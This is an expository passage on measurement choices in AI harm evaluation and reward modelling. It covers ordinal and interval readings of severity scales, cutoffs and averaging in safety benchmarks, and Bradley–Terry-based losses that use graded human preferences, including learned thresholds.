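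Clear guidelines are another reason to ask yes-or-no questions. If a policy forbids telling users how to take more than the maximum dose of a medicine, a trained rater can check whether an answer does so. Asking how badly the answer breaks the rule may only add noise. Yes-or-no questions are also cheap, and Howcroft and Rieser accept them as a starting point when the expected difference between systems is large. The risk is spending the money and then finding that the difference is too small for such questions to detect.

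Raters may also fail to distinguish between points on a scale. If they choose between 3 and 4 more or less at random, merging the two loses no information. *Rating the Raters* reduced several five-option questions in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus to two options, but kept all five for the questions on sentiment and respect. A researcher who had asked only yes-or-no questions could not have found out which questions worked with five options.

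*A researcher's guide to regression, discretization, and median splits of continuous variables* (2015), a reply to a defence of median splits, argues that researchers can avoid the drawbacks of splitting by keeping the original variable in the analysis. This argument is persuasive for research on what makes outputs harmful, but less so for deciding whether to block or release an answer, which requires a cutoff.

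The choice of cutoff depends on which kind of error is considered worse. Saakyan and colleagues counted any rating above 0 as unsafe because they considered missed harm worse than a false alarm. In one dataset, where people rated the severity of various harmful topics, this rule made every item unsafe, so the researchers raised the cutoff to 3 for that dataset. The share of unsafe items is therefore hard to compare between datasets, even within a single study.

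When several people rate the same output, the verdict can also depend on whether the evaluator averages the ratings before applying the cut or applies the cut to each rating and takes a majority vote. The diet answer got 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4. If ratings of 3 or higher count as unsafe, the average of 2.6 gives a verdict of safe. But three of the five raters chose 3 or higher, so a majority vote gives a verdict of unsafe. With an odd number of raters, applying the cut to the median always gives the same verdict as the majority vote, and neither method requires equal steps between ratings.

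### The highest grade, followed by an average

Some evaluations use an ordinal rule at one stage and an interval rule at the next. The highest-grade rule in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* is ordinal, but it needs grades to be comparable across the six categories of harm, such as dosing and overconfident claims. A 4 for a dosing instruction must be at least as bad as a 3 for false reassurance. The framework tries to ensure this with descriptions for each category. For example, "Stop your insulin" is a 5 among treatment instructions, and reassurance about symptoms that could be an emergency is a 5 among overconfident claims.

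The framework then takes the mean of three judges' grades in each category and compares six language models by their mean risk over 200 patient questions. The means range from 1.24 to 1.43 on the scale from 0 to 5, and the paper concludes that medical training neither raised nor lowered overall risk. That conclusion relies on reading the grades as an interval scale. A mean of 1.3 could come from a model graded 5 on about a quarter of its answers and 0 on the rest, or from one graded mostly 1 with some 2s.

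Its comparisons within categories use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which researchers often choose in order to avoid assumptions about the spacing between scores. But this test ranks the sizes of the differences between paired scores, so it treats a drop from 4 to 2 as larger than a drop from 1 to 0, which an ordinal reading doesn't support. A sign test would need only the order of the scores, because it counts only which answer in each pair scored higher.

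### Average severity in MME-Safety

*MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models that accept images as well as text on 3,801 image-question pairs. A language-model judge decided whether each answer was harmful and scored its harm from 0 to 10. The paper reports the share of answers judged harmful and, separately, the average severity of those answers.

An average that leaves out harmless answers can rise when a model becomes safer. Suppose a model gives 30 answers rated 2 and 10 rated 4, so its harmful answers average 2.5. If its developers eliminate all the 2s, the average rises to 4. In the earlier example, Model B looks worse than Model A on this measure, at 4 against 2, even though A has three times as many harmful outputs.

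The benchmark's overall score avoids this by multiplying the two figures. The product is the average severity over all answers, with harmless ones counted as 0:

overall score = 100 × (relevance + (1 − harmful share × average severity) + refusal) / 3

Relevance is the share of answers that address the question, and refusal is the share that contain a refusal. Severity here runs from 0 to 1, but the table gives it on the original scale from 0 to 10. Results for two of the leading models show why the combination matters.

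| Model | Harmful answers | Average severity of those | Average over all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3VL-235B | 11.3% | 6.1 | 0.69 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with reasoning | 11.9% | 4.8 | 0.57 |

Qwen3VL-235B gave slightly fewer harmful answers than Claude, but they were more severe. Claude has the better overall score, 86.2 against 85.1, but only 0.4 points of that lead come from harm. Claude's answers were more often relevant, which adds 1.4 points, and it refused less often, which subtracts 0.7. Such reversals between frequency and severity are probably uncommon, because across the 17 models a higher share of harmful answers usually went with higher severity (rank correlation 0.70).

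Averaging these scores requires reading them as an interval scale on which 0 means no harm, so that one answer scored 10 counts as much as ten answers scored 1. This reading is hard to defend because the judge is instructed to score practical instructions by how specific and usable they are, and opinions by their potential social or ethical harm. A 6 for a detailed recipe therefore need not represent the same amount of harm as a 6 for a bigoted opinion.

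Shi and colleagues checked the judge's severity scores against human ratings by comparing answers in pairs, because people differ in how they use absolute scores. The judge agreed with people on 92 per cent of the comparisons, which is good evidence that it orders answers as people do. However, this agreement provides no evidence about the distances between scores, which the average depends on.

### Equal steps and two cuts in SEA-Guard

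*SEA-Guard* uses labels with evenly spaced values to prepare training data. A language model judges each text ten times, choosing from "Safe", "Safe-Sensitive", "Sensitive", "Sensitive-Harmful" and "Harmful". The two in-between labels are meant to express uncertainty. The researchers average the values of the ten chosen labels and classify the text as "Safe" if the average is below 0.33, "Harmful" if it is above 0.66, and "Sensitive" otherwise.

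An even split between "Safe" and "Harmful" judgements becomes "Sensitive", while seven "Safe" judgements and three "Harmful" ones average 0.30 and become "Safe". The final label so mixes how harmful a text is with how sure the judge was that readers can't tell from the training data which of the two produced it.

The damage seems limited in practice. Native speakers who checked samples of the data found that about 92 per cent of the safety labels were right. However, those samples came from texts that had passed a filter, which removed any text whose label didn't match the harm level the researchers had requested when generating it, and so probably removed many of the difficult cases. The finished safeguard classifies text only as safe or harmful, so errors in the spacing between harm levels matter mainly near the boundary between those two classes.

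### Ranks that become equal steps in AI Harmonics

*AI Harmonics* applies its ordinal reading to 816 expert annotations of AI incidents. The framework ranks nine groups of people by how serious harm to them is, from artists and content creators (1) to the general public (9), rather than grading each incident. A kind of harm scores high if it mostly affects the groups for whom harm is ranked most serious.

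The framework calculates the score as the area under a curve, but the formula simplifies to

score = (average rank − ½) / number of groups

Political and economic harm has the highest score, 0.85, or an average rank of about 8.2. Financial and business harm has the lowest, 0.51, or an average rank of about 5.1. The paper points out that changing the general public's value from 9 to 10 would leave the results unchanged, but this is only because the formula replaces the user's values with the ranks 1 to 9. Averaging those ranks treats the steps between them as equal.

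Suppose one kind of harm always affects users (rank 6), while another affects artists (rank 1) half the time and the general public (rank 9) the other half. Their average ranks are 6 and 5, so the first looks worse. If harm to the general public counted as 20 instead of 9, the order of the groups would stay the same, but the second kind would average 10.5 and look much worse. *AI Harmonics* therefore treats its rankings as ordinal when it collects them and as interval data when it combines them.

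Its robustness tests change the order of the groups but never the spacing between them. Randomly swapping neighbouring groups up to five times barely changed the rankings of harms, with correlations of at least 0.97. More drastic reorderings have a large effect, and the score for political and economic harm can range from 0.13 to 0.86 depending on how a user ranks the groups.

Ranking harms by who was affected also limits the result, because a death and a bruise count the same if they happen to members of the same group. Physical harm scores below political harm because the physical harm incidents mostly affected vulnerable groups and users, who rank below the general public.

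An evaluator relying only on order could compare the shares at or above each rank, as with Models A and B, and accept that some pairs can't be ranked. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* comes close to this. A language model rates each incident in 13 categories of harm, on five levels from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic", and the tracker counts incidents, which doesn't require deciding how many moderate harms equal a catastrophe. But "Negligible" also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so the lowest level combines slight harm with missing information.

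## What reward models learn from binarised and weighted preferences

Raters who compare two answers often record how much better one is. Standard reward model training uses only which answer they preferred, so developers who use this method first binarise the graded preferences.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

The standard method comes from a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a reward, and the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

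P(first answer preferred) = σ(*g*), where *g* = reward of the first answer − reward of the second

Here σ is the same function as in the ordered logit model. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged, so the rewards have no fixed zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes a reward model as a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measuring device.

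Training looks for rewards that make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The probability of all the choices together is a product. Its logarithm is a sum with one term for each comparison, and reversing the sign turns that sum into a loss to minimise. If *g* now stands for the reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, each comparison contributes

loss = −log σ(*g*)

The slope of this loss is −(1 − σ(*g*)), so training on a comparison widens its gap. The size of the slope is 0.50 at a gap of zero and 0.05 at a gap of 3. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that training therefore concentrates on pairs the model does not yet tell apart. But the slope never reaches zero, so a wider gap always lowers the loss and a single comparison has no best gap.

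Suppose a rater compares the chatbot's diet answer with two alternatives. She rates advice to see a doctor as significantly better, and a copy of the diet answer without its one spelling mistake as slightly better. Once a developer merges the two labels, training applies the same loss to both comparisons and pushes the scores apart in the same way, with no indication that the first gap should be larger.

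A reward model can recover some information about the strength of a preference from disagreement between raters. If three out of four raters prefer one answer, the opposing gradients cancel when σ(*g*) is 0.75, which gives a gap *g* of ln 3, or about 1.10. If 19 out of 20 prefer it, the gap is 2.94. With binary labels, the size of the gap therefore reflects how consistently raters choose an answer, not how much better they find it. If two answers differ only by a spelling mistake and every rater prefers the correct one, the gap would grow without limit even though nobody thinks the mistake matters much.

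The Bradley–Terry model also turns these choices into an interval scale. If raters prefer a harmless answer to a moderately harmful one 90 per cent of the time, and the moderately harmful one to a severely harmful one just as often, each gap on the scale is ln 9. The gaps add up, so the model predicts that raters will prefer the harmless answer to the severely harmful one 98.8 per cent of the time. The distances on this scale measure amounts of harm only if raters choose more consistently when the difference in harm is larger.

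### Merging and dropping levels at Meta

According to its reports on the Llama models, Meta collected graded preferences and then stopped using the grades. For *Llama 2* (2023), raters chose the better of two answers and labelled it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons this way.

One of Meta's tests gives good evidence that raters used these labels in order. Meta trained a helpfulness reward model without any information about the labels and checked how often it gave the higher reward to the answer that raters had preferred. Its accuracy was 54.5 per cent on pairs with the lowest label, then 59.8, 66.9 and 79.1 per cent at the next three levels. We would not expect accuracy to rise at every step if the labels were unordered categories. The result doesn't show whether the order reflects the size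 of the difference between answers or the raters' certainty, because a reward model would do better as either increased.

For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta still asked annotators to rate how strongly they preferred a response on a four-level scale, with the lowest level now called "marginally better". It trained only on pairs labelled "significantly better" or "better", treated those two labels alike, and discarded the other pairs because it considered their responses too similar.

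Discarding the weakest preferences is easier to defend than merging the strongest ones. An accuracy of 54.5 per cent is barely above guessing, so the lowest label probably contained little information about which response was better. The "slightly better" label contained more. Merging the top two levels hides a distinction that the earlier reward model was not trained on but still reproduced, with accuracies of 79 and 67 per cent.

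Discarding weak preferences may do more harm over time. *Llama 2* reports that raters chose its lowest label more often as the models improved, so a developer with good models would discard more of the data. The reward model would also learn only from clear differences and then have to judge small ones. For example, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 answers to each prompt from its best Llama 3 model and kept the one with the highest reward, and answers from the same model to the same prompt are often similar.

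### Three losses that use the strength

Developers who want to keep the levels have mostly modified the Bradley–Terry loss in one of three ways.

- The margin loss, from *Llama 2*, subtracts a margin *m* from the gap: −log σ(*g* − *m*). Stronger preferences get larger margins.
- The scaled loss multiplies the plain loss by a weight *w*: −*w* log σ(*g*). Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, introduced it at the chip company Nvidia.
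- The soft-label loss replaces the rater's choice with a probability *p* that the chosen answer is better: −*p* log σ(*g*) − (1 − *p*) log σ(−*g*). Afsharrad and colleagues trace it to a 2024 report on Apple's language models.

The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the two rewards apart when they are equal. The numbers in brackets are typical values for the three labels, from strongest to weakest.

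| Label | Plain | Margin (3, 2, 1) | Scaled (3, 2, 1) | Soft label (0.95, 0.85, 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 | 0.45 |
| Better | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Slightly better | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The ratios within a column matter more than the differences between columns, because a developer can scale every push by changing the training step size. The push from a "significantly better" rating is 1.3 times as large as the push from a "slightly better" rating under the margin loss, 1.8 times as large with soft labels and 3 times as large under the scaled loss.

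The losses differ more once the gap has started to widen. The next table follows the strongest label.

| Gap | Plain | Margin 3 | Weight 3 | Soft label 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.02 | −0.04 |

At a gap of 3, the reward model already scores the right answer well above the other. The plain loss has almost no gradient there, while the margin loss has the same gradient as the plain loss at a gap of zero. The scaled loss has its largest gradients when the model scores the wrong answer higher.

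Only the soft-label loss ever pushes the gap back. Its push is *p* − σ(*g*), which reaches zero when

*g* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

With a soft label of 0.75, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two responses' rewards is ln 3, about 1.10. Three votes out of four would produce the same gap. With a single hard label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, even if a margin or a weight is added.

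Raters never say how far apart the labels are, so the developer sets the spacing by choosing the numbers. Afsharrad and colleagues give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example probabilities for four levels. These are evenly spaced, but the best reward gaps are 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62, so the step between the top two levels is about two and a half times the step between the bottom two. Weights vary even more between projects. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes an earlier reward model, INF-ORM, trained with weights of 10, 3 and 1 for "much better", "better" and "slightly better". One "much better" label therefore counts as much as ten "slightly better" labels, whereas for Wang and colleagues it counts as much as three.

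The spacing affects the result when raters disagree. If one rater finds the advice to see a doctor significantly better than the diet answer, and another finds the diet answer slightly better, the best reward gap in favour of the doctor answer is 0 under the plain loss, 0.41 with soft labels, 1 with margins, 1.10 with Nvidia's weights and 2.30 with INF-ORM's weights. A developer can avoid choosing these numbers by estimating thresholds from the data during training.

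### A small difference, doubt or a share of people

The three losses also depend on different meanings of "slightly better". A rater may mean that the difference is small, as with the spelling mistake. She may suspect a large difference but be unsure which answer is better, as when she doesn't know whether a dose is safe. Or she may think that most people would agree with her but many would not.

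The margin loss suits the first meaning, because it requires a wider gap when the difference is larger. The soft-label loss suits the third, and also the second if raters' confidence matches how often they are right. The scaled loss treats a strong preference as more evidence, as though several raters had made the same choice. Wang and colleagues justify it partly by the size of the difference, since a reward model should learn more from pairs that differ greatly, and partly by doubt, since raters make more mistakes on slight preferences.

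Written instructions often mix these meanings. The lowest label in *Llama 2*, "negligibly better / unsure", covers both a tiny difference and a rater's doubt. Wang and colleagues told raters to use "slightly better" when the difference was minor "or a matter of personal preference", so that label covers both small differences and cases where people disagree.

Their instructions also made the levels partly categorical. Raters could choose "slightly better" only if the answers were equally correct, followed the request equally well, and differed in clarity or formatting. They were to choose "much better" if only one answer was correct. A trivial factual error could therefore count for more than a page of confusing prose, although the instructions also allowed "much better" for major differences in readability.

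The meanings overlap in practice. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested this on HelpSteer3, a later Nvidia dataset, by checking whether a rater whose label was held out was more likely to prefer an answer when other raters preferred it more strongly. The test supports the relevance of the strength labels, but the paper cautions that it does not show that the steps between them are equal or that they are accurate as probabilities. *Llama 2* also reports that raters agreed more often about pairs with larger differences. A soft label can therefore be a reasonable approximation even when raters are thinking only of the size of the difference, though it will fail for small differences that everyone notices.

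### Finer labels in a simulation

The most developed theory of soft labels depends on the third meaning. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) give each level a number between 0 and 1 and assume that raters are right on average, though any single rater may be far off. They call this assumption the wisdom of the crowd. Under this assumption, if 70 per cent of people would prefer the first answer, the average label from randomly chosen raters must be 0.7, whatever scale they use.

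Under this assumption, finer scales reduce the noise in each label. The table shows one way raters can satisfy the assumption when the true share is 0.7.

| Scale | Labels that raters give | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1 (70%) or 0 (30%) | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 (40%) or 0.5 (60%) | 0.7 | 0.06 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 | 0.8 (67%) or 0.5 (33%) | 0.7 | 0.02 |

Liu and colleagues prove that graded labels of this kind never have a higher Rademacher complexity than binary ones. Rademacher complexity measures how easily a family of models can fit random noise. To compute it, a researcher gives each training example a plus or minus sign by coin toss, finds the model in the family whose losses correlate most strongly with the signs, and averages that correlation over many rounds. If the value is high, some model in the family can match almost any random pattern, so a good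 fit to the training data is weak evidence of good performance on new data. Finer labels therefore do no harm by this measure, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they help by any particular amount.

The researchers trained two small reward models on labels from each scale and on "oracle" labels, which give the exact share for each pair. The table shows the models' accuracy, averaged over five runs, on RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 comparisons from outside the training data.

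| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.767 | 0.824 |
| Three levels | 0.802 | 0.858 |
| Five levels | 0.810 | 0.858 |
| Oracle | 0.819 | 0.870 |

Most of the improvement came from adding the third level, a tie. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, results with binary and five-level labels differed by less than half a percentage point.

Liu and colleagues generated these labels without human raters. They converted the gaps from a larger reward model into shares of an imaginary population, then drew labels at random so that the averages matched those shares. The labels satisfied the assumption by construction, so the experiment doesn't test how people use a scale.

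Raters can easily violate the assumption. Suppose 95 per cent of them prefer the copy of the diet answer without the spelling mistake, and all of them call the difference slight. If "slightly better" counts as 0.75, the average label is 0.725 instead of 0.95, and the best-fitting reward gap falls from 2.94 to 0.97. That smaller gap might well suit a developer who cares about the size of the difference, but it understates how many people agree.

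The binary labels in the simulation were also noisier than those a developer gets by merging levels. For a pair with a true share of 0.7, three in ten of the simulated binary labels favoured the less popular answer, while none of the five-level labels did. Merging a person's "slightly better" into "better" doesn't change which answer the label favours, so the difference between 0.767 and 0.810 probably overstates the loss from merging.

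Liu and colleagues suggest bringing human labels closer to the theory by telling raters that "slightly better" means 75 per cent of people would prefer the answer. This would give the label a definite meaning, but raters would then be predicting other people's preferences instead of reporting their own. Raters can answer those two questions differently, as the DIVE raters did when they scored harm to themselves and harm to others.

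If several raters judge each pair, the developer can instead use the observed share of raters who preferred each response. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, used this approach on three classification tasks, including judgements of politeness. Models trained on the full distribution of raters' labels were at least as accurate as models trained on the majority label, and their predictions were on average 32 per cent closer to the raters' distribution by a standard measure of distance.

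The soft labels may not be the reason. In *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), models trained on hard labels drawn from the raters' distribution did about as well as models trained on soft labels, and better when only a few raters had labelled each image. Neither study trained reward models, but if the results carry over, a developer who keeps every rater's vote and uses the plain loss would lose little compared with soft labels. Keeping only the majority choice would discard the information about how raters disagreed.

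### The losses on human preferences

The modified losses have brought smaller and less consistent gains with labels from people. In *Llama 2*, margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 raised the helpfulness model's average accuracy from 62.5 to 62.9 per cent, and margins a third of that size raised it to 63.0. Most of the gain was on pairs labelled "significantly better". Although the margins were meant to preserve degrees of preference, they pushed the rewards towards two separate clusters, and larger margins had a stronger effect. Meta warned that this could affect later training, because methods that train a language model on rewards can be sensitive to how the rewards are distributed. It dropped the margin for Llama 3 after finding that the benefit shrank as the data grew.

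*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that soft labels made a reward model learn less from wrong or ambiguous preferences but did not help it separate similar answers, while a margin helped slightly. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) reports that neither a margin nor label smoothing, which applies the same soft label to every pair, improved results consistently.

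Wang and colleagues got better results on RewardBench with the scaled loss. They trained their reward models on 6,766 pairs, starting from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

| Loss | Overall | Safety | Hard chat questions | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 90.5 | 80.3 | 97.9 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 94.6 | 78.5 | 94.8 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.2 | 83.5 | 96.0 |

The scaled loss scored highest overall, though the margin loss was best on safety and the plain loss on reasoning. The overall lead was a modest 1.2 points, and some of it could be due to luck, because the researchers chose each model's learning rate and final checkpoint partly by its RewardBench score.

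The way they prepared the data may also have disadvantaged the plain loss. They averaged the three most similar labels for each pair and discarded the 22 per cent of pairs whose average rounded to zero. For example, if two raters chose "slightly better" and a third chose "slightly worse", the average was a third of a point from zero, so the pair was dropped. This removed much of the disagreement from which the plain loss could have learned the strength of preferences, and left the graded label as the main source of that information.

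In a larger comparison, Afsharrad and colleagues trained three base models on two Nvidia datasets and tested each on two benchmarks. Of the three modified losses, the scaled loss did best in five of the twelve combinations of base model, dataset and benchmark, the margin loss in four and soft labels in three. No loss was best for every base model on either dataset.

The differences between the losses nearly disappear in language models trained on these preferences. Wang and colleagues used the plain, margin and scaled losses in direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. On a test of 500 difficult requests, the resulting models scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 respectively, with margins of error of about 2.7 points. The choice of loss appears to matter less than whether the labels are reliable.

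*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) replaces fixed margins with margins based on which of two preferences is stronger. This comparison requires only an ordinal reading of strength, although the margins are still numbers.

### Absolute ratings and preferences

A developer could also skip comparisons and train a reward model to predict absolute ratings. Wang and colleagues were the first to compare the two approaches on the same answers. Raters scored each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4, then said which answer in each pair was better and by how much.

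Preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores between the two answers. A difference of one point accompanied 58 per cent of slight preferences, and a difference of three or four points accompanied 93 per cent of the strongest ones. This is further evidence that people use the preference levels in order, but it is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the same raters had just scored both answers and may have wanted to be consistent.

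Preferences also contained information that the ratings lacked. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases. A five-point absolute scale cannot record such differences.

A reward model trained to predict the helpfulness score did about as well on RewardBench as the best model trained only on preferences, scoring 93.0 against 92.7. Training on ratings first and preferences second raised the score to 93.7. When the researchers instead calculated the second-stage preferences from the ratings, the score was about 92.9, no better than with ratings alone. According to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple's reward model also combined the two kinds of feedback. It learned mainly from preferences, and grades for single answers helped to stabilise it.

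Ratings and preferences agreed much less in an earlier study by Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023). *Peering Through Preferences* collected ratings from 1 to 7 and, separately, choices between two answers, with "equal" as an option. It reports that the ratings and choices disagreed for about 60 per cent of pairs. The table breaks down the 500 pairs that people judged.

| Relation between ratings and choices | Share of pairs |
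|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% |
| Tied ratings, but a clear choice | 27.5% |
| Different ratings, but "equal" as the choice | 17.5% |
| Opposite answers preferred | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreements involve a tie in one format. Whole-number ratings produce many ties, especially as about 80 per cent of the answers scored above 4. Reversals are less common, but they make up about a third of the pairs where neither format gave a tie. Some of these reversals must come from ordinary disagreement between raters, since people matched the majority choice of three others only 63 per cent of the time, even with half credit when one side chose "equal".

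The format may still have changed what raters paid attention to. Bansal and colleagues describe a pair of answers where raters who compared the two preferred the denser one and found the other dull. Raters who scored each answer alone marked the denser one down for not following the instructions.

The format of the evaluation also affected which reward model looked better. The researchers trained one on ratings and one on choices, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the results with another model's answers, the reward model trained on choices improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the model trained on choices improved it by 4.3 points and the one trained on ratings by 5. An evaluator who tests a reward model only in the format it was trained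 on may therefore overestimate it.

Rewards learned from preferences are relative, so they don't show whether an answer is safe. Wang and colleagues' best preference-trained model gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer with a reward of −15 was as likely to be the preferred answer in its pair as the rejected one.

### Severity levels in training data

Meta dealt with this problem in *Llama 2* by having raters mark each answer as safe or unsafe, as well as choose the safer one. It added a term for these marks to the safety reward model's loss. With a fixed cutoff on the reward, the model identified 90.4 per cent of unsafe answers, up from 73.0 per cent without the term. Its accuracy in choosing between answers rose only from 63.7 to 64.5 per cent.

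The binary safety label distinguishes the two answers in only 18 per cent of Meta's safety comparisons, where one answer was safe and the other was not. The reward model chose correctly in 94.3 per cent of these cases. In another 35 per cent of comparisons, both answers were unsafe, and its accuracy was only 59.9 per cent. Degrees of harm matter most in these pairs. If a reward model cannot distinguish an insult from instructions for a bomb, training on its scores will do little to make a language model produce the less harmful answer.

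PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset from Peking University, labels harmful answers by kind of harm and by three levels of severity, from minor to severe. It records preferences about harmlessness and helpfulness separately. A developer can use the severity levels to form pairs in which the less severe answer wins. With the plain loss, this requires only that the levels are in order and that each level means the same thing for every kind of harm.

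Weighting preferences by the gap between ratings also requires a judgement about how far apart the levels are. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* includes a scheme for answers rated good, normal or bad, which gives a pair a weight of 1 if both answers have the same level, 3 if they are one level apart and 10 if they are two apart. The step from good to normal therefore counts as much as the step from normal to bad. On a harm scale, the same rule would give the step from safe to minor harm the same weight as the step from moderate to severe harm, which few people would accept if severe harm includes deaths.

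Severity levels cannot rank two answers at the same level, so a developer still needs direct comparisons for those. Meta's raters compared answers directly when both were unsafe, and the low accuracy on those pairs suggests that such comparisons are hard to learn from unless severity labels accompany them.

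## Reward models that learn the spacing between levels

Margins, weights and soft labels all require a developer to decide in advance how much more "much better" counts than "slightly better". Afsharrad and colleagues instead estimate the spacing between levels from the ratings. They apply the ordered logit model to the gap between two answers' rewards and adjust the thresholds along with the rewards during training.

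Statisticians have used similar models since at least 1967, when P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper added ties to the Bradley–Terry model. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) notes that their version is an ordered logit with two thresholds, one on each side of zero.

### Six thresholds for seven levels

Afsharrad and colleagues used two Nvidia datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. In both, each pair of answers has a label from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), so the model needs six thresholds.

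Suppose these are −6, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 6, and the reward model scores advice to see a doctor 2 points above the chatbot's diet answer.

| Label for the advice to see a doctor | Range of reward gaps | Probability at a gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worse, to any degree | Below −1 | 0.05 |
| About equal | −1 to 1 | 0.22 |
| Slightly better | 1 to 3 | 0.46 |
| Better | 3 to 6 | 0.25 |
| Much better | Above 6 | 0.02 |

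The thresholds in this example are symmetric around zero. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the thresholds must mirror each other this way if swapping the two answers only reverses the sign of the label. Their symmetric version therefore learns three thresholds, while the asymmetric version learns all six.

Since the order of the answers is arbitrary, a real asymmetry would mean that position affects raters. Wang and colleagues found a small imbalance in HelpSteer2, where raters preferred the second answer in 41.6 per cent of pairs and the first in 36.5 per cent. They note that stronger models may have written more of the second answers.

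### The likelihood loss and the all-threshold loss

The likelihood loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed label. For a label between thresholds *a* and *b*, the push on the gap *g* is

σ(*a* − *g*) + σ(*b* − *g*) − 1

This is zero when the gap is halfway between the thresholds. If every rater calls the diet answer with its spelling mistake corrected "slightly better", the gap settles at 2, whereas under the plain loss it would grow without limit. "Much better" has no upper threshold, so its loss becomes the margin loss with a learned margin, −log σ(*g* − ζ₃), where ζ₃ is the top threshold.

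The all-threshold loss instead adds up a penalty for each of the six thresholds, based on whether the gap is on the correct side. A gap that is further off falls on the wrong side of more thresholds, so it gets a stronger push. The table shows the pushes for the thresholds above.

| Gap | "Slightly better", likelihood | "Slightly better", all-threshold | "Much better", likelihood | "Much better", all-threshold |
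|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 2.04 |
| 5 | −0.86 | −1.13 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 8 | −0.99 | −1.87 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

The paper's printed formula for the all-threshold loss gives "slightly better" the same loss as a tie. This contradicts the paper's definition of the levels and is probably a numbering error. If the code has the same error, the results below understate how well this loss can work.

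### Why the thresholds need a penalty

If a reward model places every training pair in the right range, multiplying all its rewards and thresholds by the same number greater than 1 lowers either loss. In the example, doubling them raises the probability of "slightly better" from 0.46 to 0.76, and quadrupling them raises it to 0.96. Training can therefore keep increasing the numbers without learning anything more about the answers, whose ranking stays the same.

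Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared thresholds. The thresholds and rewards settled with this penalty but kept growing throughout training without it.

The penalty makes the thresholds harder to interpret, because their size depends partly on a number the developer chose. It also penalizes the outermost thresholds most, so it may change the spacing. The paper plots the thresholds during training but does not discuss the resulting gaps between them. It therefore leaves open whether "much better" should count three times as much as "slightly better", as in Nvidia's weights, or ten times as much, as in INF-ORM's.

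### Results on two benchmarks

The table compares the new losses with the three older ones on RewardBench, where a model's score reflects how often it gives the better answer the higher reward.

| Dataset and base model | Margin | Scaled | Soft label | Likelihood, symmetric | Likelihood, asymmetric | All-threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 0.802 | 0.757 | 0.722 | 0.843 | 0.809 | 0.820 |
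| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 0.749 | 0.800 | 0.694 | 0.779 | 0.767 | 0.783 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.807 | 0.768 | 0.777 | 0.792 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 0.771 | 0.781 | 0.805 | 0.807 | 0.765 | 0.764 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 0.727 | 0.756 | 0.699 | 0.749 | 0.704 | 0.687 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 0.707 | 0.730 | 0.700 | 0.764 | 0.685 | 0.674 |

The symmetric likelihood loss came first in three of the six rows, and a simpler loss came first in the other three. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, the symmetric likelihood loss came first in four of six. It averaged 0.711 over all twelve combinations, compared with 0.694 for the scaled loss, 0.691 for the margin loss and 0.668 for soft labels.

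Learning the thresholds cannot fully explain the symmetric version's lead, because the other two versions also learned them and averaged only 0.680 (all-threshold) and 0.676 (asymmetric), below the scaled and margin losses. Afsharrad and colleagues interpret that lead as evidence that human preferences are symmetric. But fitting three extra numbers to thousands of comparisons should make little difference, so unstable training or luck could also explain the gap.

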